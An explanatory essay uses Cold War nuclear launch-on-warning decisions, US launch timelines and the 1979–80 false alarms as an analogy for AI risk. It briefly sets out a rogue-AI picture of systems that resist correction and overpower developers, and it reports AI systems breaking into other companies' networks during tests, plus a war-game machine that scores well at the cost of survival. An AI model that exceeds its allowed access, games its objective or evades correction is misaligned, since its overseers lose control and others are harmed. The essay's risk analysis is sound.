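# Cold War Nuclear Launch Decisions as an Analogy for AI Risk

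## Two pictures of how AI could cause a catastrophe

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, many on missiles that crews could fire at short notice and could not recall. Each side used satellites and radars to detect an attack. If they reported one, a national leader with a handful of advisers would have had minutes to judge whether the report was true and whether to fire before the incoming warheads landed. No leader ever gave the order to fire. Historians and strategists have studied this decision for decades, and some writers now use it as an analogy for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

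Some writers argue that a nuclear launch decision shows the danger of AI better than the familiar image of a machine that turns on its makers. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin make a version of this argument in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They say current AI systems could bring on such a war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Peter W. Singer makes a related case in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI might destroy civilization, also traces military escalation to interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

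### The rogue machine and the launch decision

In the rogue AI picture, developers build a system that pursues goals they did not intend and resists correction. The system becomes capable enough to evade or overpower them, and then acts against people. Because the harm comes from the system's goals, preventing it means giving the system the right goals, or detecting the wrong ones and containing the system.

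In the launch-decision picture, a catastrophe can happen without a hostile machine or a hostile person. Leaders on both sides would rather avoid a war, and their sensors and computers work nearly all the time. Then a warning arrives that may be false. The people who receive it have minutes to act, fear what will happen if they wait, and cannot undo their choice. Better-behaved software would only partly help, because they would still have little time and still be afraid to wait.

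In 2026, fears of rogue AI dominated public debate. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) argues that the public was worrying about vague scenarios while two nuclear powers actually came close to war and almost no one noticed.

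Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke that story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), they called the operation off after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war."

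The episode resembles the launch-decision picture in that an analyst relied on a fallible tool and armed forces moved on a false finding. Unlike in that picture, officials had time to check the report, and they caught the error. Boarding a ship is also many steps short of a nuclear exchange, so the incident could have ended the species, as Biddle suggests, only through a long chain of further decisions. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems can also be read in more than one way. Biddle compares them to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. People who fear rogue AI see them as close to what they had predicted, because the systems pursued their tasks by means their developers had not intended.

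### Wiener and push-button war

The two pictures share an early source, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960). Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the article, he argued against the common belief that machines must stay under people's control because nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it.

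Wiener's evidence came from IBM's checkers programs. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, uses them to score each possible move, and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and shifts its weights toward those that went with wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this practice, the machine could beat its programmer. He also argued that even if people can eventually understand anything a machine does, their criticism comes too late if they understand it only after the machine has finished.

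Wiener also thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Programmers could not train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. They would have to use war games instead. A war game has rules for scoring victory, and if those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire.

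Wiener also described the rogue machine in the same article. He compared the makers of intelligent machines to slaveholders who want their slaves to be both clever and obedient. He held that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that the dominance of machines foreseen by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler was coming nearer.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie." He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or follow from them. This is a stronger objection to Wiener's remarks on slaves and masters than to his argument about war games. The war machine in that argument needs no will, because the disaster comes from its scoring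 rule, which it follows exactly.

In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia, the United States or both were toying with the idea of letting learning machines choose when to use the bomb. He suspected that people wanted such machines not only for speed and accuracy but also to shift responsibility for a terrible decision onto a device that they did not fully understand but took to be objective. He also doubted that "failsafe" design, which makes a device fail harmlessly, would be enough, since engineers can apply it only to dangers that they have already recognized.

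In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because of a miscommunication (Vox, *How AI might actually start a nuclear war*, 2025). In *The Terminator* (1984), people have "trusted" a network of defense computers "to run it all," and the network decides to exterminate them (key lines quoted in Campo, *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*).

Most scholarly comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons do not concern either film's plot. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The decision to launch is not among them, though Hatz's criteria left out some writing on AI in weapons and military decision support. Another common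 comparison treats AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. That criticism mostly does not apply to the launch-decision analogy, which concerns how people come to make a fatal choice and does not require AI to resemble a bomb.

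### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe provided the most useful vocabulary for separating the two pictures. Most analysts at the time sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses the technology unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances, even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

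Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking what would happen if one person or system had behaved differently. Changing one malicious person's motives or access could remove much of the danger of misuse, and a more careful engineer might do the same for an accident. When the risk is structural, the danger stays about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

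They also show how structure can contribute to an apparent accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

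Under this scheme, the rogue machine is an extreme accident. The launch decision is mostly a structural risk, although a false alarm within it would count as an accident. The distinction affects who works on each risk. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe coauthored, divides accidents into two types. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and a mistake is harm that it causes without realizing it. The plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely, given ordinary safety engineering, and think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. One safeguard they list against mistakes is keeping AI out of situations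 with extreme stakes, which a military would give up if it used AI in nuclear warning.

The categories overlap, as the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* stresses. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it is pointless to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In one example that combines the two pictures, competing companies and states hand control to AI systems step by step, because holding back would mean falling behind, until the systems run the world. A commenter objected that "accident" was too kind a word when engineers knowingly put appearances before safety. The author largely agreed, adding that malice, incompetence and incentives usually mix and that sorting cases by which one dominates may only cause confusion.

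### The railway timetables of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War to show how a technology can do harm while working properly. European armies mobilized by rail on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which many states were acting defensively into a general war.

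The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known statement of that view in *War by Timetable* (1969), where he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables." Ham, in *War by train timetable*, compares sending the first train to pushing the nuclear button, because one side's departures would provoke the other's.

Other historians doubt that the timetables had such force. Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government referred even in passing to an inexorable military timetable when it decided to go to war, and that civilian leaders weighed their options and chose. *War Planning*, a Cambridge study of the period, describes plans that kept changing and anxious, badly informed planners who reversed themselves at the last minute and improvised major changes. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum of diplomatic historians remarks that scholars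 still cannot agree about 1914 more than a century later.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the dispute and use the case only as an illustration, which is about as much as the case can support. It also differs importantly from a missile launch, because Ham grants that stopping the trains would have been difficult but technically possible, whereas a government cannot stop a ballistic missile it has fired.

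### Basic nuclear terms

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The largest arsenals combine several ways of delivering them. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles are kept on trucks or in underground silos, and an opponent can find the silos in peacetime and aim at them. Submarine-launched missiles are much harder to attack because the submarines hide at sea. Bombers are slower than missiles, but their crews can turn back.

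A counterforce strike targets the opponent's weapons and command posts, while a countervalue strike targets what the opponent values, above all its cities. A counterforce strike works best if it comes before the opponent can fire. Deterrence rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can expect to avoid retaliation by striking first. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, defines strategic stability, in its narrow sense, as the lack of any incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. Crisis stability, a closely related idea, means that neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis.

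A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy that seems about to attack. A preventive strike comes earlier, against an enemy that may become dangerous later. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to launch a preventive strike on the Soviet Union before it had built up its arsenal. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* quotes his 1950 remark, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" The United States did not follow his advice. Leaders can debate a preventive war for months, but a pre-emptive strike happens during a crisis, and a government can drift into one out of fear.

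Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications that leaders use to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes an early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Leaders who doubt that their missiles or communications would survive an attack may prepare to fire as soon as sensors report one, before the first warhead lands. Strategists call this practice launch on warning.

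Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example draws on most of these terms. AI might process sensor data well enough to let one state track and perhaps destroy another's missiles, submarines and command systems. Even if the threatened state had only defensive aims, it would then be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting that followed involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open in 2019 how plausible this was. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the same possibility as one of several ways AI development could undermine nuclear deterrence.

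## The minutes between detection and impact

To launch on warning, a government must detect an attack, judge that it is real, decide to respond and fire, all within the flight time of the incoming missiles. According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), a missile from the other side of the planet can reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the American coast can do so in about 15. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a persistent critic of launch on warning.

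### The American launch sequence

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes the sequence. When a large rocket engine ignites, American satellites with infrared sensors detect its heat almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. According to Blair, early-warning crews then have three minutes from the first sensor reports to make a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under nuclear attack. They assess at least one launch every day because so many countries now fire missiles and rockets.

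Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, then check what the satellites have reported. They have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Officers treat a signal as a real attack only if it comes from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as heat and radar echoes, so that one fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes this rule and two further checks. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference of officers compares independent sources. Knight-Boyle points out that a president could still order a launch before the radar data arrive.

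The conference usually starts with junior officials and adds more senior ones as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer running the Pentagon center would probably bring in the president immediately. Meanwhile, aides would be moving the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade. Other advisers might never join the call. Blair reports that in exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, they often weren't reached in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command took part.

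The head of Strategic Command then explains the options, in as little as 30 seconds. The options come from a book of prepared strikes that a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the "football." Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense for a quick decision, and officials cut them down to a list that a former aide likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose from the list, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait.

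The president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Proving his identity with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit," takes a few seconds. The Pentagon center holds the separate codes that unlock the weapons and sends them to the launch crews in an encrypted order about 150 characters long. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for this step, and Blair allows a couple. Missile crews check the order against codes in their safes, enter the number of the strike plan and turn their keys together. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two of them can launch it even if the other three refuse. Blair calculates that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines need about 15 minutes.

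### Two time budgets

If the last land-based missiles leave five minutes after the order, the president must give it by about minute 25 of a 30-minute flight, or minute 10 of a 15-minute flight, for them all to launch before impact. The table assumes that crews take three minutes to assess the radar data, as they do for the first report.

| | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
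|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| Crews assess the satellite data | By minute 3 | By minute 3 |
| Radar detects the missile | About minute 10 | Within minutes |
| Last moment to order a launch from silos | Minute 25 | Minute 10 |
| First warheads land | Minute 30 | Minute 15 |
| Left for conference, briefing and decision, on satellite data alone | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |
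| Left if officials wait for radar | About 12 minutes | Fewer than 7 minutes |

The president would get only part of this time, because officials must first set up the call, connect the advisers and brief the president. Missiles also need time to climb away from the explosions over their silos. In 1975, analysts at the research institute RAND calculated that American land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. On that figure, both deadlines come two minutes earlier. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified documents, released the RAND report in a collection on launch on warning.

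Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten minutes. Blair gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and to launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, gives 18 to 28 minutes. It subtracts only the time to launch, which it puts at 2 minutes for a land-based missile and 12 for a submarine-launched one, so its figure also has to cover detection, assessment and briefing.

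In 1981, Pentagon analysts examined a possible Soviet submarine attack on American command posts and communications. They found even less time to respond, because the sites would be hit 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. Even with American forces already on high alert, no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order.

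Many nuclear crises would give leaders more than a few minutes to decide. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may leave only minutes, but that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. During the Cold War, a nuclear war that grew out of fighting in Europe might also have given a president longer. Chambers and colleagues consider a full-scale attempt to disarm the United States the gravest but least likely situation in which a president might want to fire quickly. Writers who compare AI with a decision made in minutes are therefore using an extreme case of the nuclear problem.

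### Bombers can turn back

Blair estimates that a bomber takes about eight hours to fly from its American base to the borders of its target country, and commanders can recall it by radio on the way. A ballistic missile has no crew, and its engines burn for only the first few minutes. After that, its warhead coasts along a path set mostly by gravity. Nobody can recall it or, according to Knight-Boyle, disarm it in flight. Strategic Command could try to cancel a launch order, but Blair says the cancellation would almost certainly reach the launch crews too late.

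While bombers were the main nuclear force, commanders could respond to a doubtful warning by getting the aircraft into the air and deciding later whether to attack. If the warning proved false, the aircraft returned to base. Around 1960, National Security Council planners expected the radar line in the far north to detect Soviet bombers early enough for this. They were much less sure about missiles. They questioned whether American doctrine would ever permit launching "irrecallable" weapons on a warning system's data alone, and called it essential to avoid firing them in response to a false alarm.

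Missiles thus cut the warning from hours to minutes and also removed an easy, reversible first step. The United States has since taken its bombers off daily alert, and Blair estimates that loading their nuclear weapons would take 12 to 24 hours. In a surprise attack today, a president would have no nuclear force ready to send out and then call back.

### How launch on warning entered American war plans

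The National Security Archive's documents show that American officials objected to launch on warning for about two decades while the military acquired the means to do it. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars, began operating in the early 1960s and gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, consult the president and launch the bombers on alert along with some of the missiles.

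McNamara opposed launching on warning. In 1962 General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, argued for early-warning satellites, saying they would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was furious and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack. That August McNamara refused to deploy the satellites. He thought they were too expensive, and stronger silos had made early warning less important.

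Missiles were becoming faster to launch. In the fall of 1962, the Secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that crews would be able to launch all 20 Minutemen in the first complex within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. By 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, were worried that Soviet submarines could keep the missiles from launching by exploding warheads above the silos. The planners judged "fire on warning" the best military response but politically unacceptable, and expected the political objections to weaken as warning systems improved.

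In the early 1970s, the Air Force deployed infrared satellites that gave nearly 30 minutes' warning of an attack by Soviet land-based missiles and were expected to produce fewer false reports than the older sensors. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. Senior civilians still called it reckless. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he also thought the United States might be forced into it, because the Soviet Union was building missiles that might soon be able to destroy the Minutemen in their silos.

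That fear eventually prevailed under President Carter. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a credible ability to launch under attack might deter the Soviet Union but was no substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. According to the study, the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Secretary of Defense Harold Brown favored the option as an interim measure, and planners included a Minuteman-only version in the nuclear war plan that took effect on October 1, 1979.

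William Odom, an Army officer on the White House security staff, urged his superiors that fall to cancel it. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected that the targets were largely Soviet silos that would already be empty. He added that if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first American explosions could destroy many of the warheads arriving behind them. His superior seems not to have passed the memo on, and within weeks NORAD had a famous false alarm.

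President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13) of 1981 was deliberately vague about launch on warning. The United States was not to rely on it in an "irrevocable manner," but the directive did not rule it out, and Soviet planners were to remain very uncertain about how the United States would respond. Bombers, which could be recalled, were to be ready to take off on warning. Later in the decade, planners expanded the launch-under-attack option to include bombers and submarine missiles. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president criticized the high-alert posture, but neither changed it.

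### The arguments for and against keeping the option

Brown had made the main argument for launch on warning in the early 1970s, before he ran the Pentagon. If the missiles may already have been launched when an attacker's warheads reach the silos, the attack becomes, in his words, "relatively risky and unattractive." The capability can deter an attack without any promise to use it, which explains why officials from Henry Kissinger to Reagan preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning.

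Chambers and colleagues still find this convincing. They also think critics exaggerate the pressure on a president. If an enemy attacked only some of the silos, hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, as well as submarines and bombers, so the president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. They rate the chance of a large American launch against a nonexistent attack as extremely low, and they note that a president can always choose to wait.

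Blair doubted that waiting would feel like a real choice. He described officers working through checklists, expecting the president to authorize retaliation at once, a practice known as "jamming" the president. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, agreed that the military had never in practice accepted the official idea of absorbing the first wave of an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, argued against the option, stressing that a hurried president might fire in response to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. It proposed adding an explicit option to delay the response, called "decide under attack."

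The strongest argument against haste is that the submarines would survive. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* notes that the short timeline is meant to save the silo missiles, although most American nuclear weapons are on submarines that such an attack cannot reach. An enemy who destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation. The threat to fire the silo missiles early therefore adds some deterrence, but much less than it would if the United States had no submarines. RAND's analysts had reached a similar view by 1975. They wanted the ability to launch under attack for its deterrent value, but did not think saving the silo missiles was important enough to require using it.

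A president might still feel pressed to act early for fear that an attack would kill the country's leaders or cut the links to the submarines. Launching the silo missiles faster is a poor remedy, and the opposing camps largely agree on a better one, which is to protect nuclear command and communications. Blair wanted the government to make this its top priority in modernizing the forces, and Chambers and colleagues put it among their most important recommendations.

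### The United States, Russia and China

The United States still keeps the option of launching before incoming missiles hit. Knight-Boyle reports that in 2025 crews could launch land-based missiles as little as two minutes after receiving an order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon is replacing many of the systems behind a launch decision, which by one estimate total about 250. Knight-Boyle warns that the new systems may be more open to cyberattack than the old ones, which were largely safe because they weren't connected to the internet.

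Soviet practice is harder to establish. In the 1970s, American intelligence came to believe that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force could launch in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as warning systems improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. The evidence for present-day Russia is stronger. In October 2018, President Vladimir Putin described a policy that closely resembles a counterstrike on warning. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

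China long relied on a small nuclear force that would strike back after an attack. For several years, the US Defense Department's annual reports on China's military have described a move toward launch on warning, supported by new silos and early-warning satellites. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2026, against about 3,700 for the United States, according to AI Frontiers. The new silos expose China to the same threat of a first strike that worried American planners in the 1970s.

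### Do hypersonic gliders cut the window to single digits?

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that AI is already shrinking the decision window by enabling a new kind of weapon, the boost-glide vehicle. Vehicles of this kind, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, ride up on a rocket, separate from it and maneuver through the atmosphere toward their targets. Singer credits their maneuvering partly to AI-enabled controls and navigation. He says they can steer around sensors and get much closer before they are detected, which cuts the window from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

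Knight-Boyle's account of the infrared satellites implies that they would detect a large booster's heat almost at once, whether it carried a glider or anything else. Singer also grants that gliders do not fly substantially faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would therefore lose few of the 22 minutes in the earlier budget. Singer's comparison is also uneven, because 15 to 30 minutes is roughly the whole flight of a ballistic missile, and most estimates already gave the president under 10 minutes of it.

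A ballistic warhead follows a predictable path, so crews can estimate its target soon after launch. Knight-Boyle expects that they could not do this for a glider, which can change course. Gliders also fly lower than ballistic warheads, and ground radar cannot detect them until they come over the horizon. If officials insisted on radar confirmation, they might get it only minutes before impact, so Singer's figure is plausible in that sense. Chambers and colleagues also expected maneuvering weapons to cut the time for a response, and in 2019 they thought that systems able to track such weapons were many years away.

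A few gliders could not destroy hundreds of silos, so they have only a limited effect on the argument for a quick launch. They are more worrying as a threat to the president or to command posts, where a handful of hits might be enough. Advanced cruise missiles could be even harder to detect, because they fly low and do not need the large booster that the satellites detect. The satellites could also be attacked. In 2024 American lawmakers warned about intelligence that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Without its early-warning satellites, the United States would lose its earliest warning of both ballistic missiles and gliders.

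## False alarms and how far to believe a warning

A president who launches on warning has to trust the warning, and several Cold War warnings were false. The American cases are the best documented. A run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led two senators to investigate, and the government has since declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time. Historians know the Soviet and Russian cases mainly from interviews given years later.

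### Warning conferences

In 1980, duty officers watched for an attack at four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon center and a backup center in Maryland. When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, they joined a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of call. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

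| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about one threat assessment conference for every 37 possible threats. They held no missile attack conferences in those years or before.

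Many false indications came from the way the sensors work. Satellites can detect heat from sources on the ground and in the atmosphere that resembles the heat of a rocket engine. Engineers could make the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors might then miss a launch. Radars had similar trouble. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Random faults in computers and communications equipment also produced false information. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

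Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects in the sky. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon center put William Odom, the White House officer who opposed the launch-under-attack option, on a call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the call to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." Strictly speaking, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the secretary of defense into the call. He held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

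The other case, on the night of March 14, 1980, involved real Soviet missiles, which submarine crews fired from near the Kuril Islands during training. The computers first estimated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference call ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles were coming down on the Soviet Union's Kamchatka peninsula. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had started to taxi. Odom thought the call might have been avoidable but that the officers were prudent to hold it.

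### November 9, 1979

Five weeks after Odom's early call, a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning display, which then showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically sent the same warning to other command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo that Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

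NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation appeared on the regular display in a way nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Journalists reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many writers still repeat that account, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

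In response, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and had the military's reports. However, he was also giving Carter reassuring points to make to Congress and the press.

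SAC and the Pentagon center received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD, and officers there noticed within a minute that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. A 2020 document collection from the National Security Archive gives a more alarming account. It reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that, eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The accounts conflict on the most important point, whether the officers responsible for judging the attack ever believed it was real.

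The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could hardly blame Brezhnev for worrying. Shulman told the secretary of state that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

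### The 46-cent chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, the device that prepared them randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit.

According to Brown in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on May 28, and the Maryland center's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody took any action except to start a technical investigation.

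The next failure lasted longer. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, the SAC duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. Six minutes after the first report, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, 200 missiles appeared on the screen at the Pentagon center, which had shown none until then. The duty officer there called a missile display conference. His screen then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

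By this stage, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. The duty officer nonetheless raised the call to a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This set off the precautions that go with such a conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Brzezinski (1980) informed the Pentagon that the president's airborne command post in Washington had taxied into position for takeoff before an officer told it to hold.

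Officials gave very different figures for how long the alarm lasted. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, put it at about three minutes. Brown gave 32 minutes from the first false display to the end of the conference, with SAC standing down a minute later. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo from the following week, Brown (1980) wrote that the right people had recognized the error in two or three minutes. The officers therefore seem to have needed about three minutes to suspect the truth and another half hour to act on it fully.

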